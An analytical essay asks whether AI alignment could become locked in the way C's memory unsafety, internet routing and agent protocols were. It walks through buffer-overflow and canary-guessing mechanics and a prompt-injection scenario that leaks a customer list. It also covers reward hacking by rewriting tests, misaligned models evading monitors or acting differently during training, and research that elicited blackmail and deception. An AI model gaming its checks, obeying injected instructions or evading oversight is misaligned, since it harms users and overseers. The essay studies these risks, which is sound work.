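# Locked-In Software Insecurity and Unaligned AI: Where the Comparison Breaks Down

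## How insecure computing became hard to replace, and how AI models are made

Locked-in insecurity is a security flaw in a basic design that persists because people have built too much on the design to replace it. Computing has several such flaws, mostly from choices engineers made between the 1960s and the 1980s for small machines whose users often knew one another. Those choices stayed when the machines joined a worldwide network. Much of computer security since then has consisted of retrofits, which are protections that engineers add to a system after settling its basic design.

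Some people who study artificial intelligence fear that alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, could end up like computer security, as a layer on top of something unsuited to it. Most alignment work today starts when a model already has much of its ability. The fear could come true if nobody designed the present way of building AI with alignment in mind and enough products come to depend on it. To judge the comparison, readers need to know how the old security flaws arose, why they stayed, and how developers make AI models.

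### A copy that runs past its buffer

The best known of the old flaws belongs to C, the programming language that Dennis Ritchie developed at Bell Labs in the early 1970s and that still forms the core of most operating systems. C lacks memory safety, a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory outside the areas it may use. A few lines are enough to show what can go wrong:

```c
struct {
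    char name[16];
    int  is_admin;
} user = { "", 0 };

memcpy(user.name, input, length);
```

The program sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name. On most machines, the next 4 bytes hold a whole number, which is 0 if the user is an ordinary visitor and any other number if the user is an administrator. The last line copies `length` bytes of a name that came from outside the program.

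Suppose a visitor sends 20 capital A's. The first 16 fill the buffer, and the other 4 overwrite the zero in the next 4 bytes. A computer stores a capital A as the number 65, and four of them read as one number make 1,094,795,585. Because that is not zero, the program now treats the visitor as an administrator. It may do this without crashing or showing a warning.

In a language with bounds checks, the program would compare 20 with 16 and stop before copying. The C standard leaves the result of an out-of-bounds access undefined. Fedora's defensive coding guide, *The C Programming Language*, warns that an optimising compiler (the tool that turns C into machine instructions) can therefore assume such an access never happens, and that GCC, a widely used compiler, has sometimes removed programmers' own security checks as a result. Attackers also tend to want more than a changed flag. Many buffers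 sit near the address of the instruction that the processor will run when the current procedure ends, and anyone who can overwrite that address can make the processor run instructions of their choosing. According to Google, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024 as programmers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages.

### Why C left the check out

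A bounds check needs the size of the buffer, which C does not store with the buffer. Ritchie (1993), in *The Development of the C Language*, traced this arrangement to two earlier languages, BCPL and B. In both, an array (a row of memory cells) was represented by an extra cell holding the address of the first cell in the row, and `V[i]` meant "add i to V and go to that address". C dropped the extra cell, but when an array's name appears in an expression, the compiler still converts it into the address of the first element. A procedure that is passed an array therefore receives its address but not its length.

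BCPL stored the number of characters at the front of each string. B instead marked the end of the string, partly because the count had to fit into 8 or 9 bits, which limited the string's length, and partly because Ritchie and his colleagues found a count less convenient to maintain. C kept the end marker, so a simple string copy in C continues until it reaches one, however far away that is.

Ritchie did not discuss bounds checks by name, but the circumstances he described make a fairly strong case for leaving them out. Ken Thompson wrote the first version of the Unix operating system on a PDP-7, a machine with 8K words of memory. The PDP-11 that followed had 24K bytes, and early Unix used half of them. Programs in B ran so much slower than programs in assembly language (the machine's own instructions in readable form) that the group discounted the idea of rewriting the operating system in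 B. C had to be small and fast enough to replace assembly. Storing a length for every array and checking it at every access would have used memory and time that the group was already short of. The benefit would have been slight, since the people who could type an overlong name into the machine were mostly colleagues. Type safety and interface checking, Ritchie wrote, "did not seem as important then as they became later".

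Stricter languages had their own problems. The original Pascal allowed only fixed-size arrays, which programmers found restrictive. Algol 68 had flexible arrays, but they were complicated to implement, and not every compiler fully supported them.

Some people already knew how to do better, though. Multics, the large operating-system project that Bell Labs was abandoning in 1969, used a restricted subset of the PL/I language that made many common programming errors less likely. Neumann and Watson (2010), in *Capabilities Revisited*, add that its way of managing the stack, the memory where running procedures keep their working data, inherently avoided buffer overflows. But Bell Labs had concluded that Multics would take too long and cost too much to deliver what it promised, and Thompson and Ritchie wanted something that worked on the machine they had. It is hard to call their choice a mistake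 given what they knew in 1972.

### How the choice became hard to undo

Programmers were reluctant to break existing C code from very early on. When Ritchie added a new "and" operator to C, he left the old one in an awkward place in the order of operations so that people could convert their B programs more easily. He later thought a clean change would have been better. The existing code was then the work of a small group. By 1977 there was much more of it, and compilers still accepted careless mixtures of numbers and memory addresses because programs in the older style persisted. During the 1980s, C compilers appeared for nearly every kind of machine. The committee that wrote the first official standard, finished in 1989, agreed that a new form of function declaration was better than the old one but that banning the old one was not feasible, so it allowed both.

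In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, spread across the early Internet, partly by overflowing a buffer in a common Unix service. The service read its input with `gets`, a C library function that has no way to specify the buffer's size. Despite this, the 1989 C standard kept `gets`, and the committee did not remove it until the 2011 edition.

Economists call this kind of process path dependence. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* defines it as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, rather than simply on current conditions. Its opening example is the railway gauge that George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts and that high-speed trains still use. Path dependence can end in lock-in, where switching to a better design costs more than any single user or firm would gain. A locked-in design stays in place because of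 its installed base, which is all the copies in use and the products, skills and habits that depend on them.

The standard account of how lock-in happens concerns typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the QWERTY keyboard became the standard when the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s and rival layouts were on sale. His answer was touch typing, which teachers developed on QWERTY from the start. A keyboard is worth more to an office if trained typists know it, and a layout is worth more to a typist if many offices use it, which David called technical interrelatedness. The whole system also became cheaper to use as it spread. Finally, typists' investment in learning QWERTY was hard to reverse. Retraining them was expensive, while manufacturers could rearrange keys at little cost, so manufacturers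 adopted the layout typists already knew.

C fits this account rather well. Operating systems, libraries and applications written in C rely on each other's conventions, and new software written in another language has to work with them. Each additional C programmer made the language a safer choice for the next employer. Programmers needed years to learn C well, and the existing body of C code took even longer to write.

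W. Brian Arthur, an economist, turned the idea into a model. In the simple version that Puffert reproduces, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between techniques A and B. Half of them like A better and half like B better. The favourite starts with a payoff of 10 and the other with 8, and each payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted that technique. With *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> earlier adopters, a person who likes B will nonetheless take A once

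8 + *n*<sub>A</sub>/10 > 10 + *n*<sub>B</sub>/10, that is, once *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > 20.

Until then, A's lead rises and falls like the lead of heads over tails in a series of coin tosses. Once it passes 20, everybody chooses A. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, described the process as a random walk with absorbing barriers, meaning that chance determines which barrier the walk reaches and it cannot leave that barrier afterward.

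Neither technique is better in that version. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argued that the economy can also lock in to a path that is not efficient. A second set of payoffs, this time the same for everyone, shows how:

| Earlier adopters of the technique | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
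| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The second compares slightly more than 10 with 4 and also takes A. B never gets its first adopter, even though it would have been far better for a large population.

### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, doubt that this happens much. They point out that anyone who knows the payoffs in the table can profit from them. The owner of B can sell below cost to the first adopters and recover the loss from later ones, and buyers who expect B to become popular have reason to choose it at once. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* therefore separates three situations that others treat as one. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known, which is regrettable but not a market failure. Or people may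 stay with a worse option although a better one is known and switching is worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the last as real evidence against markets, and they think it needs very restrictive conditions, because someone must know enough to choose correctly and yet fail to profit from that knowledge. If switching would cost more than it brings in, they consider it efficient to stay put.

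Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) also disputed the typewriter example in *The Fable of the Keys*, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its rival, the Dvorak layout. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most, and that the experiments behind the larger claims were dubious. He grants them this but notes that they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won, through typing lessons from third parties. He adds that in the cases economists usually cite, people could not foresee the payoffs, so no one could steer towards the better outcome.

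QWERTY thus shows how lock-in happens, but it is a poor example of the damage lock-in can do. With C, the damage from memory errors is well documented, and the dispute is over whether anyone could have avoided it at reasonable expense. The original decision looks regrettable, but the harm seems to have been unforeseeable, since few people in 1972 were planning for attackers on a global network. The decisions to keep C code in later decades are harder to classify, because rewriting old, working code is expensive and introduces new errors. For a lot of that code, the owners were probably right not to try.

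But the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe requires someone who can collect the gains from the better standard, and the gains from secure software are spread widely. When a flaw lets thieves into a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and the firm that wrote the program often bears little. Switching to secure software can therefore be worth the cost for everyone taken together, but not for any firm that would have to switch. Lock-in, as defined above, requires only that switching not be worth the cost to those firms.

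### Two other foundations with the same history

C is one of several such foundations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Foundational Security for Software* traces today's insecure software to three legacy design choices, among them unsafe languages and operating systems whose parts all run with high privilege. Ordinary applications also run with more privilege than they need. On a conventional desktop system, a program has all the privileges of the user who starts it, so a card game can read or delete that user's tax records. Researchers designed systems in the 1970s and 1980s that gave each program narrower permissions, as Neumann and Watson recount, but these saw little general use. New designs still have little chance of adoption unless they can run the old software.

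Internet routing has also been hard to secure. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989, to tell neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach, and the original design gave those neighbours no way to verify the claims. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan, announced a route to some of YouTube's addresses and drew in traffic from much of the world for about two hours. A network gains little from proving its own claims until other networks check them.

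### How a large language model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is made quite differently from a C program. Engineers write the code that trains and runs it, but nobody writes the weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Training produces these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. They specify a long series of multiplications and additions that turns a piece of text into a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next.

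Pretraining is usually the first and largest stage in making an AI model. Developers collect text, typically trillions of tokens, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. They score each prediction by a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss. Over many batches, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

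A model that has only been pretrained is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. It can write a scammer's letter as readily as a doctor's, since both occur in its training text. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts that text, so whether a statement is honest or harmful affects the loss only insofar as it influences which words come next.

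In post-training, developers usually start by training the model to imitate examples of good answers. Then people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict those choices and score new answers. Reinforcement learning changes the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers often reward the model when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a program's tests. Post-training makes models more capable as well as better behaved, but if a model can earn the reward by rewriting the tests, training may strengthen that habit.

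At deployment, developers add instructions and software around the finished model without changing its weights. The written instructions go ahead of each conversation. Filters, often smaller models, screen requests and answers for forbidden material. Monitors check what the model does when it can run programs or send messages, and some also check the reasoning it writes before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring.

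Alignment work can enter at any of these points. Most of it currently takes place in post-training and at deployment. Measures that developers add after pretraining are called bolt-on alignment here. Built-in alignment works through the pretraining data, the training objective or the architecture, for instance by removing documents that teach dangerous skills before pretraining begins. Post-training happens before release, can use a large part of the computing budget, and changes the same weights that pretraining produced, so "bolt-on" does not mean a patch sent to customers. Pretraining on text followed by training with rewards is an example of an AI paradigm, a general way of building AI, and it has already outlasted many individual models.

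### Misalignment, misuse and vulnerability

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions that its developers did not intend and would reject. People often use the word for anything harmful that an AI system does, which is too broad for a comparison with computer security. For example, if a company's AI assistant for answering customers' email sends the full customer list to an outside address, whether that is misalignment depends on the cause.

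Perhaps an employee who meant to sell the list told the assistant to send it. This is misuse, because the assistant did what its user asked and the harmful aim was the user's. Or perhaps an outsider sent the company a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the list, and the assistant treated that line as an order. In that case the system, like the C program with the 16-byte buffer, has a security vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make it do what its owner has forbidden.

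In the remaining case, nobody wanted the list to be leaked. Training had rewarded the assistant for closing customers' requests quickly, so it attached the whole file, the easiest way to settle a customer's question, despite an instruction to keep the file private. This is a mild case of misalignment and involves no hidden plan, although the definition also covers a model that pursues an aim of its own and conceals it.

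The categories overlap. A user who gets a model to drop its refusals with a cleverly worded request is exploiting a vulnerability to misuse it, and a misaligned model might exploit a buffer overflow in the computer it runs on. They differ most in where the harmful behaviour starts. The flaw in the C program can go unnoticed for twenty years and do nothing until somebody sends it a name that is too long, whereas a misaligned model needs no attacker and may cause harm during ordinary work.

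## The argument from insecure software to unaligned AI, premise by premise

The fear that alignment will go the way of computer security is an argument by analogy, and it is easier to judge with its steps laid out separately:

1. Computing adopted foundations that were not secure by design.
2. Wide adoption locked those foundations in.
3. Retrofits have been costly and incomplete.
4. Today's AI paradigm is likewise not aligned by design.
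5. Developers and their customers are locking that paradigm in too.
6. So alignment added later will be costly and incomplete, and developers should steer the paradigm now.

C, desktop privileges and Internet routing support premises 1 and 2 well. Premise 3 holds at least roughly, although some retrofits have worked much better than others. But even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires the assumption that whatever made retrofits difficult in computing will work the same way on trained models. The advice to steer now further assumes that somebody can steer a paradigm and knows a better direction for it.

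AI differs from older software in ways that affect premise 5 and the conclusion in 6. Developers replace AI models often, which counts against premise 5, because a product that its makers keep rebuilding may never lock in. The difficulty of detecting and repairing misalignment bears on 6, since it could raise or lower the cost of late alignment. The possibility of irreversible harm also bears on 6, because it affects how much an incomplete retrofit matters. Partial security was tolerable when software breaches usually led to lost money or stolen records, but partial alignment may not be if one AI failure could do permanent damage.

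### The same argument about agent protocols

A narrower version of the argument is about how AI models connect to other software, rather than the models themselves. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the early Internet's protocols with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP gives AI agents, which are models that can take actions through other programs, a common format for using outside tools. By February 2026 there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer these tools. The Internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected machines.

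Old choices have already started to persist. In March 2025 MCP added optional access control for restricted servers. It relied on a registration method that many server developers lacked the expertise to set up correctly, and one study found a flaw in this method on 96.6 percent of the servers it tested. The November 2025 version moved to a better method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work, which is much the same reason the C committee kept `gets` in 1989.

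In April 2026, the security firm OX Security reported that the official MCP software passes certain launch commands to the operating system without checking them. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting in the usual way. Anthropic replied that the missing check was not a flaw in MCP, because the design assumes that the settings containing the commands are trustworthy. It left the safeguards to application developers.

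This is decent evidence for premise 5 about protocols, but much weaker evidence about models. A protocol is more useful to each user when others use it too, whereas a company gains little from using the same model weights as other companies. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers frequently update the models behind agents, so the weaknesses shift within months, but an update can also improve security.

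They point out another, less comforting difference. Secure versions of the main Internet protocols worked years before most people adopted them, but many problems in agent security have no robust technical solution yet. If the same is true of alignment, part of the obstacle is that the better design does not exist, and starting early would not by itself remove it.

### Lessons from twenty years of security failures

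*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022) makes the strongest case from inside the security profession. elspood, a pseudonymous practitioner who had worked on both attack and defence since 2000, used to teach software developers that "security doesn't happen by accident", and applied the same principle to alignment. If nobody designs a system to withstand a particular kind of failure, it will be vulnerable to that failure, though its owners may be lucky enough never to trigger it. elspood used to ask teams for three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as a customer who orders 2<sup>64</sup> + 1 items, more than a 64-bit counter can hold, or one who pays minus $100 and asks for a refund.

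Every year, elspood told one organisation that its website allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker enters code into a form and the site later delivers it to other visitors' browsers, which run it. Each year the organisation wrote a more complicated filter against the latest attack, and a new attack got past it. The lasting fix was to encode whatever the site displayed so that browsers would treat it as text. elspood still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the industry had to see many failures before most people understood the right fix. But elspood fears that with very capable AI, the first real example could be fatal.

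In elspood's experience, the best predictor of a firm's defect rate was how much its leaders supported security with incentives. One employer threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. But the market rarely applied such pressure. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, and its share price soon recovered. Customers bore much of the harm from such breaches, as the hospital's patients did in the earlier example.

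elspood also spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible for a developer to introduce, and found practical ones for roughly 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities. Buffer overflows, for example, disappeared from web applications once developers could no longer manage memory directly. AI researchers seem unlikely to accept comparable limits on what they may build. elspood judged that software security is probably orders of magnitude easier than alignment, and it remains unsolved.

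The post argued that a certain standard of formal assurance is unattainable because no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). A commenter quoted the heading *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* and replied that a checker need not decide every case. It can approve some programs, reject others and send the rest back for improvement, and programmers can write code it can approve. elspood largely agreed. In the same exchange, elspood called alignment "oblique or orthogonal" to software security in many ways and said they could imagine people solving alignment first.

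That is a large concession for an argument by analogy. elspood's experience supports premise 3 better than premise 5, since the organisation with the filters was not locked in and chose to keep patching when it could have fixed its site. The central principle also fits ordinary programs better than trained models. A web shop can refund money only if somebody writes the code for refunds, but a language model can translate Portuguese without anyone having written code for it. Training produces many abilities and habits that no one designed, and some of them may be good.

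### Is there an adversary?

elspood's title refers to a habit of thought that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described as thinking about how things can be made to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought it into debates about alignment, notably through MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional. A separate post that is also called *Security Mindset* draws a demanding standard from such writing. Someone who only looks for holes can go on finding and patching them forever. A secure system needs a positive argument that it is secure, with few assumptions, each of them nearly certain.

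Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent, argued in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that machine learning is a strange field to which intuitions from security do not transfer. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some trained networks with little loss of performance, or double a model's size and find that it still trains well, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. These examples show that neural networks tolerate careless engineering, but the evidence concerns their performance, and a model could keep its abilities through all these changes while its aims got worse.

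The stronger part of the objection is that attackers adapt to software defences. If a defence stops 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will study it, find the remaining 1 percent and use only those. But if a training method produces a model with acceptable values 99 percent of the time, Pope regards the problem as nearly solved. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not study the method and change its behaviour to defeat it. Pope acknowledges that people attack models after release with cleverly worded requests, but in those cases the adversary is the user.

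A 99 percent chance of alignment is less reassuring the more often developers rely on it. If each of 70 independent training runs had a 1 percent chance of producing a misaligned model, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>70</sup>, or slightly over half. Real runs are not independent, because developers share methods, so failures would tend to cluster. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the related argument that near-perfect alignment may not be enough when systems have so many chances to fail.

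Reinforcement learning also weakens the contrast with security, because it can find the flaws in a test without any intention to do so. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a model's attempts at programming problems uses a trick that always passes the tests without solving the problem, while honest attempts pass half the time. If each round of training multiplies how often the model uses each approach by a factor proportional to its pass rate, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts doubles each round, and after ten rounds it is 1,024 to 999. Actual training is messier, but a check that is right 99 percent of the time can produce a model that is honest much less often. Pope advises against rewarding bad actions, which he admits is not easy when the reward comes from another trained model whose makers do not fully know how it works.

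The usual reply to Pope is that alignment does involve an intelligent opponent, or may eventually. Once training has produced a misaligned and capable model, that model can look for gaps in its filters and monitors as a human attacker would. Pope agrees that such a model would be an adversary and that the security mindset would then be the right one. He denies only that the danger exists during the earlier work of training a model, when there is no such adversary yet.

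He seems to be right about a single training run that starts from random weights. The line is harder to draw in current practice, because post-training starts with a model that is already capable. If that model has acquired an unwanted aim and can recognise when it is being trained, the developers may be facing an adversary before they have finished training it.

Pope and the people he criticises agree on more than the argument suggests. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online reference work, describes the difficulty as configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it is not adversarial. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* likewise attributes to Yudkowsky the view that nobody should build a powerful adversarial optimiser. Pope wants the same thing but expects it to be far easier. So the dispute is mostly about how many of the available combinations of data and reward lead to a model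 with acceptable aims. Computer security is of little help with that question, but it is more relevant to monitors and other measures added at deployment, which have to work even if training has gone wrong.

### What pretraining supplies and C does not

According to premise 4, today's AI paradigm is in the same position as C. The comparison is weakest here. C has no memory safety at all, and anyone who adds bounds checks later has to get the array lengths from somewhere else. But a pretrained language model already contains a great deal of information about what people want.

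Many researchers did not expect this. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. At the time, leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which could not have taught it why people dislike being lied to. Language models instead learn from text in which people explain, argue about and act on their values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that pretraining yields something that understands human values "fairly innately".

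This difference matters in practice because developers can give a current language model principles in ordinary words such as "harmless" and rely on it to know roughly what they mean. An older worry was that a machine told to get everyone out of a burning building as fast as possible might take the instruction literally and throw people from the windows. A current model will normally recognise that the speaker wants the people alive, although no one has written a rule about windows. Retrofitting C would be much easier if every old program similarly held an accurate record of its buffer sizes that the compiler could consult.

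But a model can understand values without acting on them. A con artist needs to understand what the victim cares about, and pretraining also teaches a model to write like one. Transformer reports that research designed to provoke misaligned behaviour has found blackmail, deception and cheating. Blackmail depends on knowing what the victim wants kept secret.

Some people doubt that this distinction matters much for a language model, because its words are its actions. If it reliably predicts what a kind and honest assistant would write, it has in effect behaved like one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and says that models inherit humanlike motivations from pretraining, not just understanding. That would help, although human motivations include greed and spite. The prediction also has to stay the same when the assistant could gain by cheating, and later training with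 rewards can alter it. Ordinary good behaviour is some evidence that a model acts on the values it understands. It is weaker evidence about what the model will do when it could gain by cheating and nobody is checking, or about systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

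A more accurate premise 4 would be that the paradigm gives a model knowledge of human values without ensuring that the model acts on them. The argument still holds with this premise, but it is weaker, because alignment work after pretraining can build on that knowledge. People who tried to retrofit security onto C mostly had nothing comparable to build on.

### What an analogy can establish

Critics of AI pessimism often object to arguing by analogy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares support their case with parables and analogies rather than evidence. They are hardly neutral, since they were answering people who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, but their complaint is fair against anyone who treats the history of C as proof of what will happen to AI.

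The history can still provide a reference class, a set of similar past cases from which to start a forecast. That class has to include foundations that people replaced. Anyone who looks only at C and Internet routing will conclude that foundations never change, because people remember those two for having stayed. The ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew, ran on a protocol called NCP, for example, until 1 January 1983, when its operators switched NCP off for good and moved to TCP/IP. An official rival never displaced TCP/IP, and by the early 1990s the committees designing that rival were doing much of their work by email that ran over TCP/IP.

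Even a fair collection of cases would not give a probability that alignment will be locked out in the same way. There are too few of them, and nobody knows how to weigh a programming language against a method of training neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues are suitably careful on this point. They do not claim to have shown that MCP has a security deficit, only that the conditions for one are present. The same approach works for AI models. Each mechanism that kept insecure software in place suggests something to check:

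| What kept insecure software in place | What to check in AI |
|---|---|
| Old and new parts had to work together, so no one could easily switch alone | Which products depend on one model or one way of training it |
| The firms that could fix a flaw often did not bear the loss | Who pays when a misaligned model does harm |
| Programmers had spent years on skills and code that a new design would devalue | How much of a developer's data, hardware and expertise would carry over to another paradigm |
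| Buyers could not easily tell a secure product from an insecure one | Whether anyone can tell an aligned model from one that behaves well only under test |

The answers may differ within one product. A company might be able to replace the model behind its email assistant in a day but need months to rebuild the tools connected to it.

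## What security retrofits have achieved and what they cost

Premise 3, that security retrofits have been costly and incomplete, is true of most of them, but the results vary widely. Google has cut memory-safety flaws in Android to a fraction of their former number while leaving most of the old code in place. Engineers at Boeing rebuilt a helicopter's software so that attackers inside one of its computers could not disturb its flight. Internet routing got a partial fix about fifteen years ago that many networks still do not apply. There is much less to fear if late alignment turns out like the Android retrofit than if it turns out like the routing fix.

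Engineers have three main ways to retrofit security. They can add mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, isolate the parts they do not trust, or gradually replace the unsafe component.

### Making a flaw harder to exploit

A stack canary protects a procedure's return address, which attackers often target because it determines what instruction the processor runs when the procedure ends. The compiler adds code that places a random number, the canary, between the procedure's buffers and this address. A buffer overflow that reaches the address also overwrites the canary. Before the procedure ends, the program compares the canary with a saved copy and stops if the two differ. Programmers can add this protection to old code by recompiling it.

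A canary would not have stopped the visitor who sent 20 capital A's, because the administrator flag comes directly after the name, before any canary. Attackers can also sometimes guess the canary. On 64-bit Linux, seven of its eight bytes are random, so guessing them all at once is hopeless. But some servers replace each crashed process with a new copy that has the same canary. An attacker can then overwrite only the first random byte, try values until the process survives, and move on to the next. Each byte takes at most 256 tries, so all seven take at most 1,792.

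Address randomisation loads a program's code, libraries and working memory at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who redirects the processor no longer knows where to send it. But the operating system usually moves each block of code as a whole, so one leaked address can reveal where everything else in that block is.

Both measures turn many takeovers into crashes, which can be very valuable. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes an overflow that Google's Android team found in an image library shortly before release. Android's standard memory allocator surrounds large buffers with guard pages, stretches of memory that the program may not touch. The overflow would have hit a guard page and crashed the program instead of letting an attacker take it over. Google still gave the flaw an official vulnerability number, partly because some phone makers do not use that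 allocator. Older phones can also lack protection. The Android team urges users to update because newer versions make many flaws harder to exploit (Android, 2026), but some phones no longer receive new versions.

Mitigations also have drawbacks that last as long as the unsafe code remains. Google describes a recurring burden on products and development teams, and Vander Stoep adds that years of mitigations, sandboxes and patches slowed software and programmers and still gave too little assurance. Both were arguing for a different approach, but their complaint seems fair. A canary doesn't reduce the number of overflows, so each new overflow gives an attacker another chance to get around the canary.

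### A helicopter rebuilt around a verified kernel

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after taking over a component. For instance, a browser can decode images in a separate process that has no permission to open files, so a malicious image that takes over the decoder still cannot read the user's tax records. The attacker can still reach whatever the decoder needs, and passing data between processes takes extra time. The protection also depends on the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls all the rest. In most systems the kernel consists of millions of lines of C, and a flaw there can expose every isolated process at once.

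The Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, shows how much isolation can achieve with a better kernel. Its designers built it for safety rather than security. In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired professional attackers to test it, and they gained enough control of its software that they could have crashed it or flown it anywhere they liked.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how engineers then rebuilt it around seL4, a kernel of only about 10,000 lines. seL4 is written in C, but a machine-checked proof shows that the code meets its specification. Further proofs show that no component can gain more authority than the initial policy gives it or change data without the policy's permission. The developers were therefore able to build a secure kernel in C, but they had to prove some properties that a safer language would have guaranteed.

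The helicopter has a flight computer that does the actual flying and a mission computer that talks to the ground station and handles navigation by camera. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux. The engineers retrofitted it in four steps:

1. They put the whole existing system, Linux included, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security and only made the next step possible.
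2. They split it up. One virtual machine handled communication with the ground station, another handled the camera, and a separate component managed the network. The parts could exchange data only through a few narrow channels.
3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts as small components that run directly on seL4, using a language called Ivory that prevents memory errors. The camera and WiFi software stayed on Linux.
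4. They worked out what an attacker could still do from inside each part. Someone who took over the network component, which was still ordinary C, could insert or alter messages, but the encryption component would reject any without proper authentication. Someone who took over the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew a course in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while attackers targeted its mission computer. They had all the source code and documentation, and the organisers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine to simulate a successful attack on the old software. A virus was also introduced from a USB stick. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

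This was a tougher test than most security products face, because the attackers started inside the system. Still, one team's failure in one test is limited evidence. The proofs are stronger evidence, although they don't cover the whole helicopter. They do not rule out leaks through the timing of operations, for example, and the argument from the proofs to the security of the complete system is still informal. In a simplified version of the design for a small drone, the engineers assumed that the encryption was sound and did not consider radio jamming.

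The developers of seL4 wrote this account themselves, and they say such systems cost less than traditional testing. That is plausible for Boeing, whose own engineers did most of the rebuilding and were not specialists in formal proof. But Boeing did not have to pay to verify the kernel from scratch, because the central proof was already several years old.

The article acknowledges a more basic limit of the method. It works when the boundaries between components are enough to guarantee the property that matters, and it helps less the more that property depends on how large components behave. The Little Bird can fly safely even if an attacker controls its camera. Boundaries are less effective for an AI assistant that answers a company's email, because they can keep it out of the payroll records but cannot ensure that it tells customers the truth.

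### Android replaced only its new code

Around 2019 the Android team began to write new code in memory-safe languages. For low-level work it adopted Rust, which gives programmers about as much control as C or C++ but catches most memory errors at compile time. The team mostly changed existing code only to fix bugs. Memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35 percent in 2022, 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024, so their share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

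By 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, the overflow in the image library. Vander Stoep therefore estimated 0.2 such vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on one vulnerability. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true rate could be as high as 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. People have also had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, but this might explain a factor of five or ten, hardly one of 900.

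Rust's "unsafe" blocks, which sceptics of the language often cite as a weakness, let programmers do things that the compiler cannot check. About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If these lines were as prone to flaws as C, they should contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Only one is known in Android's Rust, and it was in unsafe code.

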